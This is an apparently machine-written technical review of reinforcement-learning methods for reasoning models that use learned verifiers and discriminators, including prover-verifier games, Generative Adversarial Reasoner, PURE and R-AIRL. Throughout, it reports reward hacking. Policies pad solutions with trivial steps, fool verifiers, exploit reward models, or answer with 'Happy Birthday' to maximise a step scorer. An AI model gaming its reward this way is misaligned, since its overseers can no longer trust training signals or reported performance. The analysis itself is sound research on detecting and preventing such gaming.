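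The failure at equal size is more surprising, since a larger verifier should be better at mathematics. If Kirchner and colleagues are right that a policy can easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, retraining would correct the mistakes found so far but leave the two models just as similar, so the next policy could easily predict the mistakes that remain. The cause would then be similarity rather than size, and an equally large verifier from a different model family might do better. All the models in the experiment came from the GPT-4 family, so it can't show whether similarity or size is the cause. Retraining at equal size isn't useless, though, given the smaller gain in iterative goodharting.

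Poor settings may also explain the failures at both extremes. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of solutions only at 1/1,000 and took most other settings, such as the learning rate, from the defaults for ChatGPT.

They also varied only the verifier's size, so every change in the ratio was also a change in the verifier's ability, and other work suggests that this ability matters more than the ratio. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training against a weak verifier and a stronger one, using a separate panel of judges as the reference. The verifier's scores diverged most clearly from the panel's when the verifier was weak. The policy trained against the weak verifier peaked before training ended, while the one trained against the stronger verifier was still improving at the end. Wolf and colleagues also cite a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which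 the policy's size didn't alter the shape of the over-optimisation curve.

A policy can easily find weaknesses in a much larger verifier. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to attack reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. They rewarded the policy for responses that the target scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. Human judges confirmed that 79% of the attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model had worked. One weakness was that this model could give high scores to responses with no punctuation.

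### What surviving 8,000 steps establishes

A developer needs a reward to last only as long as the training run, and 8,000 steps is a serious test of that. The policies in the role-based runs behind these attacks apparently trained for 4,000 steps per round, so the attackers had up to twice as long. A policy can change a lot in that time. When Kirchner and colleagues trained one on right answers alone, its solutions had become largely unintelligible by step 7,000. The result at 1/100 is good evidence that retraining can keep a verifier usable through a run of this length, at least on grade-school maths with an answer key to label each round's data.

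This doesn't show that the verifier reliably rejects wrong solutions, because the SRC and CGC attacks had to raise the average score. Suppose the helpful role's correct solutions average 2. If half of an attacker's wrong solutions score 3 and the other half score −3, they average 0 and the attack fails, even though half of them outscore a typical correct solution. The average an attacker has to reach also rises if the helpful role's solutions score higher in a later round, so the attacker may need more steps even if the verifier is no better at recognising errors.

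An attack can also fail because it is weak. Bukharin and colleagues first attacked a reward model by training a policy on its score for three times as many steps as gave the best policy. This succeeded on only 8% of test prompts, while their purpose-built attack succeeded on all of them. After two rounds of retraining the reward model on the purpose-built attack's results, that attack stopped working, and they ended the process. The retrained reward models supported ordinary training for two to three times as many steps as before. But the gap between the two attacks shows why one attack's failure is little evidence that a better one would fail.

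OpenAI says the role-based game ends once the sneaky role can no longer write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. But the sneaky role may have got stuck on poor strategies, even if the verifier could still be fooled. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found this problem in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, where they alternately trained a superhuman Go program and an attacker for nine rounds. In three rounds the attacker did poorly and the program looked robust. But the final attacker also beat the programs from those rounds, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had settled on poor strategies.

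The final Go program defeated every attacker from the first eight rounds. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker from a different starting point, with less than 5% of the computing used for the program. The new attacker won 81% of its games against the program at a superhuman setting, with a variation of the strategy that the program had trained against from the beginning. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their three attacks are far from complete, and suggest adding standard attacks from other work, including some that use the verifier's internal weights. Given the Go result, another useful test would be to train several new attackers from different starting points after the last round.

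## Generative Adversarial Reasoner: scoring short slices of reasoning

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a discriminator alongside the policy, batch by batch, to judge each solution in short pieces. OpenAI's verifiers gave each solution a single score and stayed frozen while the policy trained against them. The paper comes from Johns Hopkins University and was accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2026.

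Generative Adversarial Reasoner started from two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions by R1, one with 7 billion parameters (based on Qwen) and one with 8 billion (based on Llama). The 7B policy had a 1.5B discriminator. There was no smaller Llama version, so the 8B policy had an 8B discriminator.

### From slices to a reward

These models write thousands of tokens per problem, including false starts and corrections, and the discriminator often judged such long texts unreliably. Liu and colleagues therefore cut each text at line breaks and at words such as "Wait" or "Therefore". They then merge neighbouring pieces until a new line of thought clearly begins or the slice reaches about 320 tokens. The discriminator answers yes or no to whether each slice is sound, and the policy's reward is

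answer check + (slices judged sound / all slices)

Each term lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 1. A solution with the right answer and eight sound slices out of ten gets 1.8. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages.

The main argument for this design is that it helps the policy learn from hard problems. If every solution in a group is wrong, the answer check gives no signal, but the slice scores still differ, so the policy can learn from the better attempts. Averaging the scores loses some of this detail, because every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If a solution does well overall, training reinforces its bad slices along with the good ones. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation. A separate reward for every token would be more precise, but it can make training unstable.

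Accuracy depended on slice length. On AIME 2024, the 7B policy scored between 61.0% and 61.5% with slices of 320 to 800 tokens, but only 57.4% at 160 tokens and 56.5% at 1,120. With the answer check alone, it scored 56.3%. Liu and colleagues explain that short slices often contain no visible error and very long ones usually contain at least one. At either extreme, the discriminator rates nearly every slice the same, so the score no longer distinguishes between solutions.

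### The discriminator's training

Before the joint training, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the discriminator to judge slices of reasoning. They cut R1's solutions to 10% of the training problems into slices and had OpenAI's o4-mini label each slice as sound or unsound, with a brief analysis and explanation. The fine-tuning data contained equal numbers of sound and unsound slices.

The discriminator learned to write a short analysis, then the verdict, then the explanation. Generative Adversarial Reasoner cuts this output off at 128 tokens during joint training, which usually removes only the explanation. With the cap, training took 19 hours instead of 43, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was no worse (61.3% with the cap, 60.8% without).

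In the joint training, the discriminator also learns by GRPO. Its reward is

R_source + 0.5 × R_answer

R_source is the objective of a generative adversarial network, with slices of reference solutions as the real data and an equal number of the policy's slices as the generated data. If D is 0.9 on every reference slice and 0.2 on every policy slice, R_source is −0.33. If D is 0.5 on every slice, R_source is −1.39.

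R_answer is the share of slice verdicts that match the correctness of the solution's final answer. A verdict matches if it is yes and the answer is right, or no and the answer is wrong.

Neither R_answer nor R_source directly measures whether a slice is sound. Suppose nine slices of a solution are sound and the tenth contains an error that makes the final answer wrong. Judging every slice accurately would give an R_answer of only 0.1, while rejecting all ten would give 1. R_source similarly rewards the discriminator for rejecting a sound slice if the policy wrote it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the answer-based reward is noisy and think the source reward steadies it. But the discriminator was trained directly on soundness only before joint training began, using o4-mini's labels.

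### How much co-training added

On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose from 54.0% to 61.3% for the 7B policy and from 43.7% to 53.7% for the 8B policy. Both also improved on six other mathematics benchmarks. The gains were small where scores were already high. The 7B policy rose from 94.3% to 94.8% on MATH-500, compared with 18.4% to 24.9% on the hard problems in LiveMathBench. A version for programming, which used software tests instead of the answer check, raised the 7B policy's score on LiveCodeBench from 37.4% to 43.6%.

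These figures compare each policy with its starting point, so they include whatever the answer check would have achieved alone. Liu and colleagues separated the contributions for the 7B policy:

| Training of the 7B policy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Answer check only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| With a frozen, untuned critic | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| With the frozen, tuned discriminator | 58.6% | 42.0% |
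| Co-trained on R_answer only | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| Co-trained on R_source only | 60.2% | 43.3% |
| Co-trained on both | 61.3% | 44.3% |

The answer check accounts for 2.3 points of the 7.3-point gain on AIME 2024. Adding an untuned critic made almost no difference. Tuning the critic on o4-mini's labels added 1.9 points, and co-training added another 2.7. On AIME 2025, tuning and co-training added 1.6 and 2.3 points.

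The 1.9 points may not all come from the labels, since the untuned critic apparently graded whole solutions and the tuned one graded slices. The gain from co-training also combines two effects, because joint updates kept the discriminator current with the policy and trained it on correctness and source labels that the frozen discriminator never had. A fairer comparison would train a discriminator on all of these labels in advance and then freeze it, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

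AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than either gain. For their main results, Liu and colleagues averaged 30 attempts per problem, ten from each of three training runs. This reduces the noise from sampling but not from the choice of exam problems. If the improvement varied between problems with a standard deviation of 15 points, its average over 30 problems would have a standard error of 2.7 points, as large as the gain from co-training. The tuned and co-trained versions ranked in the same order on both exams, which is reassuring, but the size of each gain remains uncertain.

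### Training without a final answer

Liu and colleagues also removed the answer check from the policy's reward. The policy stopped after three slices, before reaching an answer, and was rewarded only for the discriminator's verdicts on those slices. After 6 hours of training, it scored 57.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours with the answer check alone. The 1.4-point lead is less than half a problem, so the shorter training time is the more interesting result. The researchers suggest using the method for tasks such as mathematical proofs, where a program can't easily check the result.

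This is the same kind of reward that ruined the Countdown policy, but here accuracy improved. The task, the models and the discriminator's training all differed, and stopping at three slices also left the policy less room to manipulate the score. The result is a single accuracy figure after a short run, so it doesn't show how long the improvement would last.

"Generative Adversarial Reasoner" also tests whether the policy can pick up another model's manner of reasoning, using the same three-slice training. The researchers first trained a discriminator for 1,000 steps to distinguish reasoning by Google's Gemini from reasoning by R1. They then trained the policy and the discriminator jointly for 3,000 steps, without ever showing the policy any of Gemini's text.

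Ten students, seven of them doctoral, studied examples of the policy's style and Gemini's. They then saw 200 of the policy's slices, each beside a slice by Gemini, and had to tell which was which. They were right 82.3% of the time before the policy was trained and 55.9% afterward (chance is 50%).

The policy must have learned Gemini's style through the discriminator's score, because it had no other contact with that style. The discriminator had learned only from source labels, so the policy could raise its reward by sounding like Gemini without reasoning any better. Liu and colleagues present this as a useful way to copy a teacher's reasoning, but they don't report whether the policy still solved problems as well afterwards.

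The main experiment contains the same incentive, since R_source has twice the weight of R_answer. The reference solutions there presumably came from R1, a much stronger model than the policy. By imitating them, the policy could have learned better reasoning, which could explain some of the gain from R_source. It could also have learned R1's mannerisms, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much of each it learned.

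*TraceForge* (2026) deliberately uses this kind of reward to train for style. A critic learns to distinguish a model family's real reasoning from generated reasoning, and a generator then trains on the critic's outputs. The generator receives the answer before it writes the reasoning, so it has to write a convincing account in that family's style, not solve the problem.

### The claim about reward hacking

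Liu and colleagues conclude that their design reduces reward hacking. They recognise that the discriminator's scores could become too high, and that the policy could learn to write plausible-looking steps with little substance. Checking for this requires an independent measure of step validity, such as expert judgements of slices from the beginning, middle and end of training. Neither the paper nor its appendices include such a measure. The paper also doesn't plot the slice score during training, so readers can't tell whether the score rose while the reasoning stayed the same.

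The appendices do include examples of the discriminator's verdicts, and one of them is worrying. The policy had found a minimum value of 15. The discriminator approved the slice and explained that this was the minimum of

√(x² + 144) + √((15 − x)² + 81)

But the first root is at least 12 and the second is at least 9, so the sum is at least 21. Either the discriminator misstated the problem or it approved a wrong answer.

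Some indirect evidence suggests that training didn't go badly wrong. Accuracy rose on all seven mathematics benchmarks over 400 training steps. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices of next token are, stayed close to its original level, whereas reinforcement learning often reduces it sharply. However, the run with the frozen, tuned discriminator didn't collapse either, and it ended with higher accuracy than the run with the answer check alone. The results therefore give no reason to credit co-training with preventing a collapse.

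### Padding the average

An average of slice scores can reward padding even if every verdict is accurate. Suppose a solution has ten slices and two of them are flawed, so its slice score is 0.8. If the policy adds ten trivial but sound slices, for example by rechecking sums, 18 of 20 slices are sound and the score rises to 0.9, though both flaws remain. With enough padding, the score approaches 1.

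GRPO can turn this small difference into a large advantage. If four solutions all have the right answer, but three have slice scores of 0.8 and a padded one has 0.9, the padded solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. With a reward based only on an answer check, the only correct solution in a group of four would get the same +1.73.

The reward also includes the answer check. At equal weights, a wrong solution can get at most 1 and a right one at least 1, so padding can't lift a wrong solution above a right one. The Countdown policy had no such protection. But the check doesn't help in a group where every answer is right, and it doesn't stop training from reinforcing wrong solutions. Suppose one right solution gets a reward of 1.5 and three wrong ones get 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2. The average is 0.725, so the highest-scoring wrong solution still has a positive advantage. *What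 Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a trap in adding rewards together, because the extra terms add reward even when the answer is wrong.

*Beyond Correctness* tested a reward of the same form, which added the average of a learned scorer's step scores to the answer check. The policy wrote increasingly long solutions full of repetitive steps, its entropy fell towards zero, and its accuracy dropped below plain GRPO's. So an answer check does not reliably prevent padding, at least when the scorer is fixed.

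Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw the same behavior in a policy trained on a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the share of sound steps and 60% to a learned verdict on the whole solution. The policy took 19 steps to solve one problem early in training and 39 later, because it had started spelling out simple additions. This reward didn't check solutions against the true answer, so the result is weaker evidence about Liu and colleagues' design. Another of their rewards divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step.

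Liu and colleagues' slices make that second trick difficult because a program, not the policy, enforces the length limit. The policy can still use line breaks and words like "Wait" to influence where the program cuts.

Co-training might also discourage some padding, since R_source lets the discriminator penalise text unlike the reference solutions, but it may not discourage extra checks. R1 often rechecks its work, so adding checks may make a policy's output look more like R1's. R_answer doesn't help either, because it rewards the discriminator for approving every slice of a solution with the right answer, including the padding.

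Liu and colleagues don't report solution lengths or slice counts, which would be the simplest way to look for padding. Training with the discriminator took only three hours longer than training with the answer check alone, and some of that time went to running the discriminator itself. The solutions therefore probably didn't become much longer on average within 400 steps, but they might grow more with longer training. *PAPO* (2026) found that when a learned score for reasoning quality was the only reward, accuracy rose for 300 steps before the answers began to grow rapidly. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward reached its maximum.

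### Limiting what extra steps can earn

Like *ReCode*, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) counts the learned score only when the answer is right. Its score comes from a discriminator that compares the policy's text with human demonstrations. It also leaves policy solutions that fail the check out of the discriminator's training, so the discriminator has to learn subtler differences than obvious errors. *PAPO* also scores reasoning quality only for right answers. But in both designs, a score that rises with padding would still favour the padded version of a correct solution.

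Another option is to use the learned score only early in training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model learned to edit videos from two rewards, one for its process and one for the result. When the weights on the two rewards stayed fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the result got worse. Reducing the weight on the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem.

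Changing how the step scores combine addresses padding more directly. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the sum of its step scores plus an answer check. A sum is even easier to inflate than an average because it has no upper limit. The policy added more and more pointless steps, until some consisted of a single word or an emoji. One of their remedies replaces each step's score with

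min(score − threshold, 0)

With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scores 0.9 earns 0 and one that scores 0.1 earns −0.4. Adding more sound steps therefore earns nothing, and the policy can improve its reward only by avoiding bad steps. Gao and colleagues found that this made training more stable.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, proposed a method called PURE, which scores a solution by its weakest step. They point out that people who use step scores to select solutions often rank them by the minimum, while reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each step's score r_i by a weight:

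weight_i = exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T)

With T = 0.1, low scores get nearly all the weight. For three steps that score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted total is 0.202. Adding ten more steps that score 0.9 raises it only to 0.208, while the plain average rises from 0.63 to 0.84. Within a solution, the worst step and the steps that led to it share its low score, and later steps get almost no credit.

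Cheng and colleagues trained a scorer on human labels of individual reasoning steps, froze it, and used it to train three Qwen models. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, even in a version that also had answer checks for 10% of the problems. When they used the lowest step score instead, training remained stable for more than 200 training steps. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy over five benchmarks averaged 39.5% before training, 48.3% after training on answer checks, and 49.3% after training on the lowest step score alone.

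But the worst-step score alone eventually failed too. At about training step 270, the policy began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer rated each reasoning step without access to later ones, so it gave a harmless remark a high score even when no solution followed. This happened in every experiment without answer checks. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the policy, and choosing that version requires an answer key.

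Adding answer checks for 10% of the problems prevented this failure and gave the best average, 53.3%. Most of its lead comes from one benchmark, AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the averages were 46.0% with both rewards, 45.4% with only the worst-step score and 45.3% with only answer checks. The combination also had the highest average for the other two models, so it probably helps, but the benefit may be smaller than the lead in the overall average.

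Training could collapse even when the reward combined step scores with an answer check. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, training broke down within five updates, shortly after the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions with right answers. These solutions passed the answer check, and the step scorer had not learned to give repetition low scores. Penalising solutions that a program identified as repetitive helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

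These experiments compare the minimum with a sum, so they don't show that the minimum would beat Liu and colleagues' average. The minimum would also be hard to use with yes-or-no verdicts. A single rejected slice would reduce the score to 0, and most long solutions contain at least one flawed slice, often a false start that the policy later corrects. Nearly every solution would then score 0, and GRPO would have almost no differences to learn from. Using the minimum would require graded scores and a way to avoid penalizing mistakes that the policy later fixes.

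## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: rewards learned from expert reasoning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward. Developers can then train a policy on the inferred reward. This is useful for reasoning because worked solutions are often easier to collect than scores for individual steps. The learned reward can also score text that no expert wrote, while imitation alone gives a policy no guidance once it strays from the examples. But according to *Beyond Imitation* (2025), ordinary training on expert tokens is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning that implicitly learns a reward for every token.

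The problem has no unique solution, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a reward r scores each token. Take any function Φ of the text so far that is zero for finished solutions, and replace r with

r + Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before the token)

Over a whole solution, the added terms cancel and leave only −Φ(problem), which is the same for every solution to that problem, so both rewards favour the same solutions. Even perfect demonstrations are therefore not enough to determine which step earned the reward. This limits any method meant to give feedback on individual steps.

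Adversarial methods learn the reward with a discriminator. If it trains on source labels and the policy becomes as good as the expert, its output is one half everywhere and there is no reward left to reuse. Fu and colleagues avoided this by building the policy's own probability π into the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

When D is one half, f equals log π, which at that point matches the expert's log-probability, so f still reflects the expert's preferences. This method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), worked on simulated control tasks, and several groups have since adapted it to language models.

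### The log-odds reward

AIRL rewards the policy with the discriminator's log-odds:

reward = log D − log(1 − D)

When the reward is the log-odds of the discriminator's output, an output of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, 0.9 gives 2.2 and 0.99 gives 4.6. If the discriminator is trained on labels that say whether the expert or the policy wrote each text, its ideal log-odds are log(p_ref/p_gen), the logarithm of how many times more likely the expert is to write the text than the policy. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result, up to a constant for each prompt, for discriminators trained on pairs of responses.

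This makes the log-odds a natural reward for imitation. Under a KL penalty of weight b, the best policy is proportional to p0·exp(r/b), where p0 is the starting policy. Putting in the ideal log-odds gives

p ∝ p0·(p_ref/p0)^(1/b)

At b = 1, this is the expert's distribution. At b = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. A text that the expert writes four times as often as the policy then gains a factor of about a million over a text that both write equally often. The policy overshoots the expert's distribution and concentrates on whatever most distinguishes the expert from it. Retraining the discriminator should correct this, because text that the policy now overuses gets a negative reward.

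The reward also has no upper limit, which favours text that pushes the discriminator's output D close to 1. The table shows GRPO advantages for four invented solutions to one problem, first with D as the reward and then with its log-odds.

| D | Advantage, reward D | Log-odds | Advantage, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.69 | 0 | −1.12 |
| 0.9 | +0.39 | 2.20 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | +0.39 | 2.20 | −0.25 |
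| 0.999 | +0.91 | 6.91 | +1.62 |

When the reward is the log-odds, a single solution that the discriminator scores very close to 1 makes training discourage the two good solutions scored at 0.9. If that score comes from a stock phrase that appeared only in positive examples, training strongly rewards the policy for using the phrase.

### Positive and negative examples in R-AIRL

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), at the University of Cambridge, applied the idea to written reasoning in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call their method R-AIRL. Its discriminator is an ordinary classifier without Fu and colleagues' special form, so it lacks the built-in way of keeping a reward once the policy matches the expert. It relies on a different choice of labels:

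| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's text | Original solutions | Corrupted copies |
| Policy's text | Same answer as the expert | Different answer |

A discriminator that only recognised the expert's style would wrongly accept the corrupted copies and reject the policy's matching solutions. Style can still help it predict the label unless the expert's texts and the policy's have the same share of positives. If half of the expert's texts are positive but only a fifth of the policy's are, a text in the expert's style is more likely to be positive.

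For GSM8K, a program makes the corrupted copies by flipping arithmetic signs, changing numbers slightly or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For the other two datasets, ChatGPT-5.2 writes a plausible argument for each wrong option. MedReason draws on medical exams, and MMLU-Pro is a broad set of questions with up to ten options each.

R-AIRL's discriminator learns from whether the policy's answer matches the expert's, though the policy isn't rewarded for the match directly. This comparison is an answer check, and it produces an ordinary correctness label as long as the expert is right. The method therefore needs problems whose answers a program can compare, even though Fanconi and colleagues say it needs no external verifier.

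Like other correctness labels, these count lucky guesses as positive. Only the GSM8K corruptions counteract this, since flipping a sign in the middle of a solution can create a negative example whose final answer is still correct. On the multiple-choice datasets, the corrupted texts end in wrong answers, so a discriminator could fit every label just by judging the answer.

### Training the two models in turn

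The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy's base model, with an output layer that scores each token in the light of the text before it. It first trains alone for 250 steps, on expert texts and solutions from the unchanged policy. Then come 400 rounds of joint training:

1. The policy writes eight solutions per problem.
2. A program labels them by comparing answers and stores them with the expert and corrupted texts. The store keeps the 50 most recent batches.
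3. The discriminator makes three updates on a balanced sample from the store.
4. The discriminator scores the new solutions, and the policy makes one GRPO update.

Joint training matters because a discriminator that is frozen after warm-up doesn't stay reliable. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a chat model to imitate a stronger one. When the discriminator was frozen, the chat model began to exploit it after about 300 steps by writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. With joint training, there was no sign of this over thousands of steps.

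Continuing to train the discriminator on older solutions also helps. Ma and colleagues tested this on the same kind of chat training by replacing half of each discriminator batch with earlier comparisons. The discriminator's accuracy on the policy's latest responses fell below chance once during training instead of six times, and the finished models did 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points better in the judges' comparisons.

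R-AIRL's discriminator minimises binary cross-entropy. For a text of T tokens, with output D_t at token t, the loss is

positive text: −(1/T) Σ m_t log D_t  
negative text: −(1/T) Σ m_t log(1 − D_t)

averaged over each group and added together. (The published equation omits the minus sign for positive texts.) The mask m_t is 1 where the discriminator has to make a prediction and 0 elsewhere. The sparse version uses only the last token, the interval version every fifteenth token and the dense version all of them. Tokens without a prediction take the score of the next token that has one.

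### Sparse rewards usually did better than dense ones

Fanconi and colleagues trained three models on each dataset and compared R-AIRL with imitation (supervised training on the expert solutions). The last column shows results from training with a true answer check as the reward. All figures are pass@1 percentages.

| Dataset and model | Imitation | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
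| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 69.2 |
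| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 75.1 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 71.8 |

The sparse reward was the best of the three reward densities in seven of the nine settings, and R-AIRL beat imitation in seven. An appendix table lists dense-reward scores on MedReason that are up to 1.6 points higher. The large gains were all on GSM8K. On the other datasets, the sparse reward's lead over imitation was at most 1.7 points, less than the margin of error.

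Even the GSM8K gains are hard to interpret because the tables don't include the models' scores before training. Imitation can make a capable model worse. In *rePIRL*, for example, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 28.4% to 20.6%. Some of R-AIRL's lead over imitation may therefore exist because imitation made the models worse.

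The answer check beat R-AIRL's best density by 1.2 to 5.2 points in all nine settings. R-AIRL had already used the same comparison of answers to label its data, so on these tasks rewarding the policy for matching the expert's answer would have been simpler and more effective. The discriminator would have to be justified by its other uses or by problems whose answers can't be compared, but R-AIRL as described can't label the policy's solutions to such problems.

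Fanconi and colleagues attribute the harm from more feedback to the larger number of token-level judgements, which magnify the discriminator's mistakes. The labels make such mistakes likely, because if a solution goes wrong near the end, the dense loss marks its sound opening as negative too. At an early token, even an ideal discriminator can only estimate the chance that the text will turn out positive, and surface style may be the easiest clue. The sparse version scores a solution only once it is complete.

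The policy also gets little in return for the extra judgements, because R-AIRL averages the scores over each solution, as Generative Adversarial Reasoner does.

### Changing the labels and the limits

The appendix tests which parts of the recipe matter. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B and interval rewards, Fanconi and colleagues compared different sets of labels:

| Labels | Policy's pass@1 | Discriminator's AUROC |
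|---|---|---|
| No answer matching | 31% | 0.62 |
| Answer matching | 56% | 0.77 |
| Answer matching and all corruptions | 56% | 0.85 |

Answer matching accounts for nearly all of the policy's improvement. Without it, the discriminator mostly learns to tell who wrote the text, and the reward's correlation with correctness was 0.18, compared with 0.54 for the full recipe. These results don't rule out training without correctness labels, since *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) does so with a critic that reasons about expert and policy answers.

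The corruptions made the discriminator clearly better at ranking solutions and reduced the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11, but the policy trained on that reward was no more accurate. A higher AUROC evidently doesn't guarantee a better policy, even when training doesn't collapse.

Limiting the log-odds reward made little difference. With Llama3.2-3B on GSM8K, pass@1 was 57% when the reward was limited to between −1 and 1, 52% with limits of ±10, and 58% with no limits. So saturation, though a risk in principle, did no visible harm here. The lack of a trend also suggests that repeated runs could differ by several points. The published margins of error don't capture that variation because they account only for the choice of test problems.

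### When the reward and accuracy come apart

Fanconi and colleagues recommend plotting the learned reward and the discriminator's accuracy alongside the policy's accuracy on held-out problems. They call it decoupling when the reward rises, or the discriminator's accuracy falls towards 50%, without a lasting improvement on held-out problems. They saw decoupling more often with denser rewards.

In a generative adversarial network, discriminator accuracy near 50% is a sign of successful imitation. With R-AIRL's labels, a capable discriminator should be able to separate positives from negatives however well the policy imitates the expert, so accuracy near 50% would instead suggest that the discriminator could no longer detect errors. Either way, telling success from failure requires held-out problems with known answers.

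Even a highly accurate discriminator can give GRPO almost no training signal, because GRPO depends on score differences within a group of solutions to the same problem. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied discriminators that learn to score a teacher's response above each of the policy's in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*. They proved that, for a given average policy score, the discriminator's training loss is lowest when all of the policy's responses get the same score. In one run, about 8.5% of groups had a spread in scores below 15% of the overall spread.

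Cui and colleagues added a loss that pulls each group's scores towards a bell curve of fixed width, which cut the share of such groups to less than 2%. The loss could also create false differences in score between equally good responses. R-AIRL is less exposed because its labels separate right and wrong solutions within a group, but they don't rank the right solutions.

The dense run on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B is the most striking case of a discriminator that ranked solutions well while its policy performed poorly. The policy reached only 38.4% accuracy, even at the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those saved every 100 steps. But when the discriminator was used to choose the highest-scoring of 16 solutions from the imitation-trained model, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 81.2%, nearly matching the sparse discriminator's 81.4%.

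The discriminator also raised accuracy on the failed policy's own solutions, from 38.4% to 55.7%, so it hadn't lost the ability to judge them. One possible explanation is that the discriminator, which kept learning from the policy's latest mistakes, rewarded them earlier in training but recognised them by the end. Scoring solutions from each stage of training with the discriminator from that stage would test this. The discriminator was also badly calibrated, with probabilities off by 45 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the sparse version. An error that shifted every score in a group equally wouldn't affect GRPO, but a few extreme scores could.

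### Selecting solutions and finding errors

Choosing the solution that the discriminator scored highest out of 16 beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings across models, datasets and densities. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the failed dense policy, and most were below 6. Majority voting is a stronger baseline. On GSM8K solutions from the imitation-trained Qwen2.5-7B, voting among 16 gained 15.6 points, the sparse discriminator's choice gained 11.3, and voting weighted by the discriminator's scores gained 16.4. With two or three samples, the discriminator's choice did better than unweighted voting.

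Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the scores could locate an error. They took correct GSM8K solutions, changed one operator or number in each without changing the final answer, and looked for the largest drop in reward between neighbouring tokens. With the dense Llama3.1-8B discriminator, this drop was within one token of the change 65.8% of the time, compared with 12.1% by chance. The interval version had the highest figure, 86.1%, with a margin of seven tokens, where chance would give 56.0%.

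This is good evidence that the discriminator responds to the steps as well as the answer. But the changes were the same kinds as the corruptions in its training data, so the test doesn't establish how well it finds mistakes that models make naturally. The paper's evidence on those consists of examples. In one, the reward drops at "12 - 2/3(12) = 4". The arithmetic there is correct, so any mistake must lie in how the step applies to the problem.

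### Using the policy's own successes as the expert

*AIRL-S*, by Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), appeared two months before R-AIRL and dispenses with an outside expert. An answer check picks out the policy's correct solutions, and these serve as the reference texts. The discriminator uses Fu and colleagues' form, with a learned score f for each step and the policy's probability of writing that step. Its loss is

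−average of log D over reference steps − average of log(1 − D) over current policy steps

The current policy's steps all count as negative, even those in correct solutions. This looks contradictory, but it leads to a sensible reward. Assume that the reference texts are exactly the current policy's correct solutions and that the discriminator is ideal. A partial solution then appears among the references more often than in the policy's output by a factor of

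P(right answer | text so far) / P(right answer)

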